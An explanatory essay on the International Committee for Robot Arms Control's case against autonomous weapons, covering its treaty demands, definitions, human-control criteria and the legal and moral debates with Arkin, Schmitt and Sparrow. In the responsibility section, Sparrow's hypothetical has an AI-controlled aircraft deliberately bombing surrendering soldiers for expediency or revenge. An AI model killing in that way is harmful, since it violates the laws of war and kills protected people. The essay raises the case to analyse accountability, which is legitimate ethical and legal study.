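# The case of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control against autonomous weapons

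## What ICRAC is and what it wants banned

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is an association of academics that works for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once activated. Four scholars founded it in Sheffield, England, in September 2009. It helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and its members have addressed United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons since the first in 2014. Its initials differ by one letter from those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a much older and larger humanitarian body with its own position on these weapons.

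The founders came together because they had read one another's papers. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, recall that autonomous weapons had appeared in the planning documents of all the US forces since the early 2000s, while governments had held no international discussion of the ethical and humanitarian problems. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, told the journalist Gibson (2010) that he was no expert in ethics or law and that his contribution was technological. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund, had long experience with regulating nuclear weapons and nanotechnology. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology with a degree in computer science, wrote about military robots in terms of human rights and just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is justified and who may be killed in it. Robert Sparrow,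 a philosopher at Monash University's Centre for Human Bioethics, had already asked who could fairly be blamed when a robot commits a war crime.

### The law and the forum

Much of the argument relies on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, regardless of who started them. Its rule of distinction lets attackers target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two, so commanders have to use their judgment. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians before and during an attack.

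States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons. ICRAC's *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because it outlawed a weapon in advance and left every other use of lasers alone. The CCW's weakness is that its parties decide by consensus. As Human Rights Watch (2024) complains, a single country can therefore reject what all the others accept.

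### Sheffield 2009 and Berlin 2010

ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked only that states discuss the issue and consider prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous unmanned systems, as well as prohibiting nuclear weapons on any unmanned system and robot weapons in space. For remotely piloted weapons, with a "man in the loop", it proposed limits on range and armament and on deployments that threaten other states. It also raised the danger that all these systems would lower the threshold of armed conflict. It gave one reason alongside the proposed ban, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", and this reason does not refer to how well a machine performs.

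A workshop in Berlin in September 2010 produced a longer text, the Berlin Statement, which ICRAC dates to October. The participants were invited, and many already favoured arms control. A majority voted for the statement and 21 people signed it. Others dissented over the wording and over underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, and some could neither vote nor sign because of the institutions they worked for.

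Its signatories wanted a treaty to prohibit:

- further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robot weapons;
- nuclear arms on new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems;
- robotic space weapons.

The words "new kinds" narrow the 2009 nuclear clause, presumably because a nuclear missile is an unmanned vehicle. Tele-operated weapons would remain legal, but states would accept limits on the weapons' range, payload and endurance, on how many each state fields, and on armed systems below a minimum size.

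The ban rested on the principle that machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force or violence". The signatories applied this to killing, injuring or incapacitating people, and to starting a war or a fight between military units. They allowed two exceptions, whose terms negotiators would have to settle. One was for weapons and security systems in which automation "has long been customary", and the other was for cases with a compelling argument that automation is necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat. They rejected a third exception that armed forces were likely to want, based on the argument that military necessity will require robots to decide for themselves in order to survive and defeat their opponents. The exceptions might therefore permit an automatic gun that protects a ship's crew, but not a robot that fires in its own defence.

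In October 2013 ICRAC released the Scientists' Call, a demand for a ban with 272 signatures from computing and robotics experts, according to ICRAC's *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots*. The signatories sought a prohibition "given the limitations and unknown future risks" of the technology, and added that people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines. Improvements in the technology could remove the first reason but not the second. The number of signatures does not measure opinion in the field, since experts who disagreed had no list to sign.

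At the CCW's first meeting on the subject, in May 2014, Altmann, speaking for ICRAC (2014), asked for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. He urged states to include weapons that injure without killing, and to consider policing and border control as well as war. *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) reports that five of the 87 countries present called for a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Many more, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, stressed that people must keep meaningful control over attacks. Sharkey proposed at the same meeting that the question of autonomy be reframed as one of human control.

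### What counts as an autonomous weapon

ICRAC takes its definition from the ICRC. A weapon is autonomous if it performs the critical functions of selecting a target and applying force to it without human intervention. Whether it can navigate, take off or refuel by itself is irrelevant. In ICRAC's statement of 10 April 2018, Sharkey told delegates that the computing method "does not matter" and warned them against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI". The definition will therefore not become outdated as AI changes, but it raises problems when applied to weapons that already exist.

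The American Phalanx, a close-in defence gun mounted on warships, is an autonomous weapon by ICRAC's definition and has been in service for decades. Its radar finds an incoming missile, its computer tracks the missile, and in automatic mode the gun fires without an order for that shot. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) argues that militaries have already used autonomy "sensibly" in selecting and engaging targets. ICRAC can answer that the Berlin exceptions cover the gun on two grounds, because its automation is customary and it protects lives from an immediate threat. But ICRAC would then be conceding that autonomy in the critical functions is not enough to condemn a weapon.

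A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until there is something to attack. If an operator watches its video and picks the target, it is a remotely controlled weapon. If its software compares the camera images with a stored profile and dives at a match, it is autonomous. The same aircraft can work either way, so the label depends on how it is used, and an outsider examining the wreckage may not be able to tell which mode was on. Sharkey foresaw this difficulty when he told Gibson that nobody would make it clear whether a person was operating such vehicles.

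Landmines are a difficult case for ICRAC's definition. A buried mine explodes under whatever presses on it, with no further human decision. If a pressure plate is a sensor, and if the technique is irrelevant, it is hard to see why a mine should not count as an autonomous weapon. One may object that a mine selects nothing, because its victim sets it off. Yet ICRAC relies on the likeness when its memorandum describes a swarm of hobby drones that attack anything with body heat as a "three-dimensional moving minefield". This matters little in practice, as other treaties already deal with mines, but it does mean that even a very simple machine can be an autonomous weapon, because the definition sets no minimum of intelligence.

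### Human control and the ban

By 2018 ICRAC was putting most of its effort into saying what human control requires. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, delivering ICRAC's August 2018 statement on human control, gave the CCW three conditions:

1. A commander or operator has full awareness of the context and situation in the target area for every attack, and can perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned.
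2. That person takes an active mental part in every attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, the necessity and appropriateness of attacking it, and the likely incidental and accidental effects.
3. There is a means of rapidly suspending or aborting every attack.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) derived these demanding requirements from research on how people supervise machines, and graded five arrangements for human control.

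| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
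| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable |

He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only approved the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when that choice was wrong. Against level 4, he cites the US Patriot air-defence system, which killed three airmen when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war.

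ICRAC still asked for a ban because, as the lawyer Thompson Chengeta explained in its statement of 9 April 2018, human control over the critical functions and a ban on fully autonomous weapons are "two sides of the same coin". A law that requires a person to control target selection and the use of force in every attack already outlaws any weapon that performs both on its own. Two days later, in another ICRAC statement, Sharkey concluded that nobody can speak of meaningful human control *of* autonomous weapons, because a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous. Framing the demand as human control was also practical, because states that would not agree to a ban had endorsed human control, and negotiators can write a rule about what people must do without arguing over what autonomy is.

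The requirement of control entails the ban on autonomous weapons, but it also rules out some weapons that are not autonomous. A level 3 weapon whose operator clicks "approve" every few seconds fails the second condition outright, yet the ban would not cover it because it is not autonomous by ICRAC's definition. The ban would also not cover decision-support systems, which propose targets to people who then decide. ICRAC (2025) extended its objections to these systems in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, arguing that producing targets faster makes human judgement impossible or meaningless.

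### Three classes of risk

Sharkey set out the whole case at the CCW in August 2018, and ICRAC's general statement from that month groups it into three classes of risk.

The first concerns the law. Sharkey argued that nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with international humanitarian law. He dismissed as "hopeware" the reply that future technology will ensure compliance, saying there was no evidence for it. His claim is about what machines can do at a given time, so evidence could overturn it.

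The second argument is moral. A machine cannot recognise a human being as human or understand what it is to end a life, so a decision to kill is justified only if a human makes it. Writing the program beforehand does not make its output a human decision. Accountability is necessary but not sufficient. Sharkey held that even if a court could always find someone to punish, the killing would still lack reflection on the value of the life taken. If this is right, a machine that never hit a civilian would still be objectionable.

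The third is global security. Sharkey expected autonomous weapons to lower the threshold for using force, remove human beings as "circuit-breakers" in a crisis, create unpredictable encounters between rival algorithms, and spread to groups outside any legal framework. These worries would remain even if the machines did their task well, and some grow as the machines get faster and cheaper.

### From a general ban to a two-tier treaty

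ICRAC still wanted a preventive ban in November 2018, when Roser Martínez Quirante asked the CCW's parties, in one of ICRAC's *Statements*, for a treaty whose main purpose would be to prohibit autonomous weapons. In March 2019 Asaro told them on ICRAC's behalf that states that wanted genuine human control would, by definition, not be using such weapons.

The change is on record in ICRAC's May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which endorsed the two-tier approach that the ICRC had recommended in 2021. The upper tier would prohibit systems whose operation or effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and systems designed to target human beings. The lower tier would permit the rest under strict limits on time, space, scale and type of target. ICRAC added that the only permissible targets should be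 military objects "by nature". International humanitarian law allows attacks on an object because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank qualifies by nature, whereas a bridge or a school may qualify because soldiers use it. ICRAC insists on human judgement for targets of the second kind.

Speaking for ICRAC at the UN in New York on 13 May 2025, Asaro said regulated weapons "would be permitted to target autonomously" where the target is something like a military vehicle or installation. He refused to extend this concession to soldiers on foot because of moral objections to treating people as objects.

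The 2024 position can permit more than the Berlin exceptions did, though it can be read as a version of them in treaty language. The Berlin exceptions covered customary automation and emergencies in which lives were at stake. The 2024 position could also allow a loitering munition that hunts tanks on its own, far from anyone it protects, which fits neither exception. ICRAC now wants to prohibit autonomous weapons "that cannot be used with meaningful human control", which implies that others can be, whereas in 2018 Sharkey had called an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control a contradiction. In other respects the demand is broader. It now covers software that generates targets, as well as police and border forces, but it no longer includes the 2010 limits on the number and range of remotely piloted aircraft.

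ICRAC also changed its preferred forum. It called the CCW useful in 2014, but in 2024 it feared that a CCW protocol would leave out human rights and asked for negotiations in the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee has so far kept the CCW at the centre. On 6 November 2025 it adopted a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution calls on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

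The concession weakens some of the arguments more than others. It is far easier to tell a tank from a bus than a fighter from a farmer, so the worry about distinction shrinks. The worry about proportionality still applies whenever there are civilians near the tank. The argument from stability hardly changes. The 2024 submission illustrates it with two swarms of autonomous weapons that meet in international airspace and start shooting before any person can intervene, and everything in that example is a military object by nature.

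## Whether machines can obey the rules that protect civilians

ICRAC's legal argument comes mostly from Sharkey's papers. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) argued that robot weapons cannot tell combatants from non-combatants and cannot ensure that the military advantage of an attack outweighs the civilian casualties. His *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010) raised the same concerns about US plans to move in stages from a "man in the loop" to full autonomy. The fullest version is in Sharkey (2012), *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, where the claim about distinction rests on three separate premises, about sensors, definitions and understanding.

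### What a robot can detect, define and understand

A robot can sense its surroundings only through cameras, infrared, sonar, lasers and similar sensors. Sharkey argued that these may show that something is a human being, but not much else. Some laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He granted that some weapons discriminate weakly. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, detects a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. It cannot detect whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. An enemy air-defence radar on a school roof is still a military objective, so this example fits proportionality better than distinction, because the Harpy cannot detect the children in the building.

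The premise about definitions starts from the fact that a computer can carry out any procedure a programmer can write down. A robot could therefore obey the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" only if someone could define a civilian precisely enough. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) found no such definition in the laws of war. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol I defines a civilian, in effect, as anyone who is not a combatant.

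Machine learning has removed the need for a written definition, because a classifier can learn regularities from labelled examples. But someone must still label the examples, and ICRAC's April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General in effect applies Sharkey's objection to the labels. ICRAC argues that the categories used to label people in training data, such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group, are vague, and that the boundary of the group itself is often poorly defined. A more powerful classifier will fit these labels more closely but will not correct them.

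Sharkey's premise about understanding would hold even for a robot with perfect sensors and a usable definition of a civilian. Soldiers decide whom to attack partly by using common sense and understanding other people's intentions. His examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. He thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow settings might arrive within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable". In a footnote he added that, as a scientist, he could not exclude an unforeseen event that would change his mind.

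### A surrendering soldier and a farmer with a rifle

Surrender tests all three premises at once. IHL forbids an attack on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) accepts that a robot might pick out enemy soldiers, but he thinks it much harder to tell that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put up their hands. The signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, and some are false. Feigning surrender in order to attack is perfidy, a breach of the laws of war, and soldiers may fire on people whose surrender they reasonably judge to be a trick. A robot would therefore have to tell real intentions from pretended ones.

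Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law puts the burden of signalling surrender on the person who surrenders. Raised hands, a white flag and a spoken offer are public signals, and the other side has no duty to work out the intentions behind them. He cites South Korean sentry guns that, by some accounts, can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it.

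Perfidy is also less of a legal obstacle than Sparrow suggests. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can have it spare everyone who raises a white flag, even those faking surrender. Enemies would exploit this, as Sparrow says, but that would be a military disadvantage rather than a legal problem. A more awkward problem is that a robot probably cannot take prisoners. Sparrow points out that soldiers who surrender to one, with no troops nearby to detain them, may lawfully rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies that know this may come to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

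A farmer with a rifle may look exactly like an insurgent. Sparrow suggests that a robot might identify troops by finding any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That could work against an army in open country, but where civilians carry guns, a robot using this method would kill the farmer and the children Sharkey describes carrying empty rifles.

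Wood proposes a different test for such places, one that requires a machine to understand less. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and when there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. A cautious program would hold fire until someone pointed a weapon at friendly troops or at people whom the law protects. It would let some fighters go, such as lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, although the law would permit attacks on them. It would also spare the farmer on the way to his field, but it might shoot him if he raised the rifle at a thief who was standing in front of a patrol. Soldiers could make the same mistake, though they might know the village or shout before shooting.

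### Weighing civilian lives

Even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could harm civilians near its target. Sharkey divides this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to minimise collateral damage by choosing the right munition and aiming it well, for which the US military already had software called "bugsplat". In his example, the software selects a bomb that kills fifty children at a school near the target instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. That depends on the value of the target and on whether the strike would harm the campaign by turning local people against the attacker. Sharkey calls this a qualitative and subjective human decision.

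Asaro took the argument further in his May 2025 statement for ICRAC. He said that judging proportionality means weighing such things as a target's value to an overall strategy and civilian infrastructure's value to a family or a country, and that these values are "not intrinsically numerical or quantitative in nature". In his view, a programmer who assigns them numbers does so arbitrarily, and one who trains an algorithm to learn them from data abdicates responsibility for them. He concluded that only a moral agent who truly understands these values, from living a human life, may decide to kill.

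The claim about numbers is open to doubt. Commanders do weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and Wood observes that military lawyers have to make some rough evaluation, however contentious the figures. A commander who would accept five civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters, but not fifty, has implicitly set a limit somewhere between the two. Asaro could accept this and still insist that a person must make the comparison and answer for it, but he would then no longer be arguing that a machine would get proportionality wrong. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), the accepted legal standard is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Software might one day match such commanders' verdicts case by case.

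Better technology could therefore disprove Sharkey's premise about sensors and perhaps the one about understanding, and it has already changed the one about definitions. It could not answer Asaro's argument, because that argument is about who decides. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* says that proponents of requiring a responsible human being behind each such decision did not claim that law, philosophy or science could prove their belief, and that they "declared a new principle".

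### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, compares robots with actual soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes. A report by the US Surgeon General's office on the battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq disturbed him. A robot feels no fear or anger, so it has no reason to shoot in panic or take revenge, and Arkin thinks robots could behave better than people in some circumstances. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, left open how closely robots would match soldiers in following IHL. In the same essay, he called a ban premature and favoured introducing the weapons gradually and with restrictions.

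Arkin's proposed means is an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack a robot was about to make against coded laws of war and rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. Another part of his design imitates guilt. A number, V_guilt, rises whenever the system registers a violation, for which it relies on human input. Once the number passes a set maximum, the robot can no longer fire:

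if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions that the robot may take, and ∅ means that the set is empty.

Sharkey compares Arkin's governor to a thermostat, which nobody would call ethical for turning off the heating at a set temperature. If Arkin had named the variable "weapons disabler", readers would be less likely to think the machine had a conscience. Sharkey also objects that the governor had no sensors of its own and relied on other systems "to be developed" to detect whether it faced a wounded soldier or a baby. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) adds, citing Asaro, that rules of engagement often seem vague even to the soldiers who must apply them, so they are a poor specification for a programmer.

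The thermostat comparison does not refute Arkin's claim about casualties, since a civilian spared by the governor is alive whatever the variable is called. The objection about perception matters more, because if the vision system mistakes a man's broom for a rifle, the governor will allow the shot. But this objection weakens as recognition improves.

In its 2017 memorandum, ICRAC replies that a machine without anger also lacks compassion, which sometimes leads a soldier to hold fire when the law would allow a shot. This reply does not depend on how good the machine's sensors are. Whether soldiers' anger kills more people than their compassion saves is a factual question, and neither argument includes the figures to answer it.

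The dispute is also about how well a robot must perform. Arkin asks it to do as well as soldiers actually do. Sparrow describes two stricter standards, under which a robot must either match soldiers who make every reasonable effort or be nearly perfect. He does not choose between them, but he thinks one could defend near-perfection because a machine's ability to recognise things has no obvious upper limit. ICRAC came close to demanding near-perfection, which no human army would achieve, when it objected in 2018 that nobody could guarantee compliance with IHL.

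### Schmitt's legal reply

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied to Human Rights Watch in 2012 that the critics were confusing a weapon with its use, since a weapon that cannot recognise civilians can still be lawful where there are none. Sparrow, citing Schmitt, accepts that in submarine warfare or attacks on air defences, all potential targets may be military. Schmitt also argued that a commander can judge proportionality before releasing the weapon by estimating the likely harm to civilians.

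Wood credits Schmitt with an early version of his argument and develops it through a hypothetical attack on an enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and slightly endanger the office block next door. A small autonomous drone, which recognises uniforms well and weapons less well, would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, such as a cleaner whose mop it classified as a rifle. Wood argues that a commander could lawfully use either, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm can sometimes require the autonomous weapon.

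One objection is that the drone, unlike the bomb, targets the cleaner. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent, so it cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. Only the commander attacks, and the commander's target is the headquarters. This argument works because the building limits where the drone goes and whom it can meet. If the commander sent the same drone across a whole district to find armed men, there would be no headquarters to count as the target, and it would be much harder to estimate how many people carrying mops the drone would meet.

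Human Rights Watch, ICRAC's ally, rejects the argument that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully in places empty of civilians. It replies that defenders of cluster munitions also used to cite targets in the desert. Armed forces then used those munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a reason to want a treaty, but it does not make an attack in the desert unlawful. ICRAC has since conceded much of Schmitt's point by accepting autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature.

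ICRAC is firmer in disputing the claim that the judging can be done beforehand. According to its 2017 memorandum, commanders must take precautions throughout an attack and use all the information available to them. A weapon with sensors keeps producing information after launch, so its commander cannot treat it like a "dumb" bomb and ignore what it detects. ICRAC's conditions for human control therefore require a person who can react to changes. Human Rights Watch adds that deciding to deploy such a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack.

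Wood also starts from the information available, but his conclusion is more permissive. Under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war-crimes trial after the Second World War, a court judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. A pilot strafing a trench need not know which soldiers are too badly wounded to fight, but an infantryman clearing the trench has to look.

ICRAC's reply is persuasive for a weapon that circles a town for hours, because a market may open beneath it in that time, but weak for one that flies for thirty seconds. It also depends on a working radio link. Sparrow says the ability to operate without communications is perhaps the main advantage of autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams the link, the commander learns nothing new after launch, and would have to allow for that beforehand by choosing a smaller area or a shorter flight.

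### An illustrative error rate

Suppose an autonomous weapon screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters.

| | Present | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 95 |
| Civilians | 9,900 | 99 |

More than half of the 194 people flagged are civilians, even though the classifier is right about almost 99% of the people it screens. Civilians are so numerous that 1% of them outnumber the fighters it catches. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 4,750 fighters and 50 civilians, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a civilian. To match that rate with only 100 fighters, it would have to flag about one civilian in 10,000 instead of one in 100. Schmitt is therefore right that legality depends on where a commander uses the weapon, and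 Sharkey had reason to worry most about insurgencies.

The example leaves out how often people make the same mistake. If soldiers caught as many fighters but wrongly flagged 3% of the civilians, or 297 people, Arkin would have good reason to prefer the machine. But soldiers rarely screen a whole population. They mostly look at people who already seem suspicious, among whom fighters are more common, and they may look again before firing. An engineer could build both habits into a machine. A machine can also screen thousands of people in the time a patrol needs for a few, though, so it could make fewer errors per person and still kill more civilians.

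The figures also depend on everyone agreeing on who the 100 fighters are, and ICRAC disputes that people agree on the labels. They exclude bystanders whom an attack on a real fighter would kill.

### Evidence from tests and recent wars

ICRAC doubts that anyone can establish such error rates in advance. Its *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro delivered, says that tools for verifying and validating AI systems "do not yet exist, if they are possible at all". Up-to-date training data are hard to obtain in contested areas. AI systems also need frequent updates, and each substantial update may break something that worked before, so engineers have to test the system again. The statement adds that generative AI's design makes it produce some false outputs, which engineers can manage but not eliminate.

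The remark about generative AI proves little, because people and radars also make errors that nobody can eliminate, and the number of errors is what matters. The difficulty of testing is a more serious problem. A commander who knows that a weapon had a false-alarm rate of 1% on a test range still knows little about how often it will raise false alarms in a town where the enemy has changed its clothing, vehicles and habits since engineers collected the data.

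Evidence from Gaza concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. ICRAC's April 2025 submission cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the Israeli military's tools rely on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents of Gaza, including data from before the war. ICRAC objects that such profiling relies on statistical suspicion and guilt by association instead of recognizing an observable threat. It also questions whether predictions from historical data are reliable when a situation is changing.

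ICRAC's technical statement goes further and says that the extensive use of AI in current conflicts suggests more harm to civilians, not less. Neither document gives an error rate for the software. Civilian deaths also depend on how carefully officers check each target, which bombs they use and how many bystanders they are prepared to kill. The record in Gaza therefore cannot show how well an autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from combatants. It is more relevant to ICRAC's warning about human control that exists only in name.

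The evidence from Ukraine involves weapons that are closer to autonomous. Russian Lancet drones have circled a set area and struck a preselected target without human intervention. Ukrainian Punisher drones, working with a smaller reconnaissance drone, have hit fuel and ammunition stores. A person normally supervises both types, and it is unclear whether either has operated fully autonomously. These attacks support Wood's claim that machines can recognise military equipment, but they provide little evidence about whether machines can tell fighters from civilians. Matthew Breay Bolton, an ICRAC member, told the UN in May 2025 that autonomous weapons had "not yet been widely deployed" and so had few victims, but Wood reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in Ukraine.

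In 2018 Sharkey said for ICRAC that there was "absolutely no evidence" of future compliance. As a claim about recognition, this is now wrong. General AI models can describe in ordinary language whether a man in a photograph is holding a rifle or a broom and whether his hands are up, and can suggest what he may be doing and why. A small drone with no radio link cannot carry the largest of these models, but that is a hardware limit. ICRAC's 2017 memorandum, which described AI as "spreading sideways rather than moving upwards", and Sharkey's fifty-year forecast are also badly out of date. His 2018 remark still has some force as a claim about compliance as a whole. To show compliance, someone would have to measure error rates among people who hide, bluff and surrender, and test soldiers in the same scenes for comparison.

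## Who is responsible for a wrongful killing, and whether machine killing violates dignity

Even a weapon with a known and low error rate will sometimes kill people it should not. Two years before he helped to found ICRAC, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that nobody could fairly answer for such deaths. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use only those means of war that leave someone who can justly be called to account, morally and legally, for the deaths they cause.
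2. When an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human being did it, there are three candidates: the people who programmed it, the officer who sent it, and the machine.
3. It is unfair to blame the programmers unless they were negligent.
4. It is unfair to blame the officer for decisions that the officer did not control.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
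6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also makes the practical point that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people responsible.

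Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a stronger sense than ICRAC's definition does. He means a machine that learns from experience and acts on something like its own beliefs and desires, so that its orders influence what it does without determining it. He thinks a "fire and forget" missile that only steers itself or pursues its target raises no new ethical questions.

### Soldiers who have surrendered

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The machine fully understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wanted revenge for the recent destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

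If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. Even without a warning, a system that learns may act in ways the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer seems more like a gunner, who is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want "smart" weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than shells, and the officer did not choose to bomb the column if the machine really made that choice.

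An army could lock up or destroy the machine, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the machine suffers. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would owe the machine compensation if it proved innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines instead of soldiers.

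Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but do not understand those decisions well enough to deserve punishment. An army can still blame the officer, but Sparrow thinks this is unfair to the officer. He also thinks that blaming nobody wrongs the people who were killed.

Unlike the argument about distinction, this argument gets stronger as machines improve, at least until they become moral persons. It barely applies to the simplest autonomous weapons in use today.

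### Where critics attack the argument

The premise about the officer is the easiest to attack. An officer who sends a weapon to a place where enemy troops are surrendering, knowing that it sometimes fails to recognise surrender, has risked their lives and can be held responsible for that. Sparrow's reply works only if the machine makes its own choices, and a loitering munition that compares camera images with a stored profile makes no choices in that sense. Sparrow (2016) later came close to granting this in *Robots and respect*, where he suspects that his argument about responsibility depends on a demanding idea of autonomy and accepts that some weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all.

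Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. If a general volunteers for this, punishment seems less unfair. But Sparrow thinks the relatives of the bombed soldiers are owed both the name of someone responsible and a reason for the deaths, and the general could not give them the reason without knowing why the machine bombed the column.

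Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility throughout the military chain of command. In Sparrow's case, it might be shared by the officials who bought a weapon that was poor at recognising surrender, the staff who wrote its rules of engagement, and the officer who chose the area. This works if some of them were careless, but if they all acted reasonably on what they knew, there is no blame to share.

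States can be liable even when no individual is. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) thinks these weapons make it more important to hold states accountable for what they design and use. Human Rights Watch doubts that victims would gain much, because the US government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and so are contractors who build a weapon to its specifications without deliberately misleading the military. A no-fault scheme would pay victims without proof of a defect, but few governments would want one, and it would not assign blame. Bolton, speaking as a member of ICRAC in May 2025, asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how injured civilians would get medical care. He urged states to consider putting victim assistance into a treaty. Such assistance would help the injured even if Sparrow is right that nobody deserves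 punishment.

Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, as when a shell hits a family nobody could have known was there. Sparrow considers such accidents regrettable but tolerable, and condemns a weapon only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. But his example of the bombed column may not be typical. Most wrongful killings by machines would probably be misidentifications, which look much more like the accidents he tolerates.

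Other critics reject the first premise. Human Rights Watch quotes some who think it a mistake to sacrifice "real-world gains consisting of reduced battlefield harm" so that there is always a person to hold accountable. If an autonomous weapon killed ten civilians where soldiers would have killed thirty, and nobody could answer for the ten, Sparrow's premise would still forbid the weapon. He can defend this as something people owe their enemies, but the twenty additional deaths count heavily against it.

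### The accountability gap in law

The legal version of the argument does not assume that the machine has beliefs and desires. As Human Rights Watch explains, a crime consists of an act and a mental state, usually intent. A weapon has no intent, and international courts try only natural persons. Programmers and commanders are directly responsible if they meant the weapon to commit a crime, which will be rare. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are also responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But a machine without a mental state commits no crime, so the superior had no crime to prevent. The superior may also have had no warning of the attack, or no working radio link to stop it.

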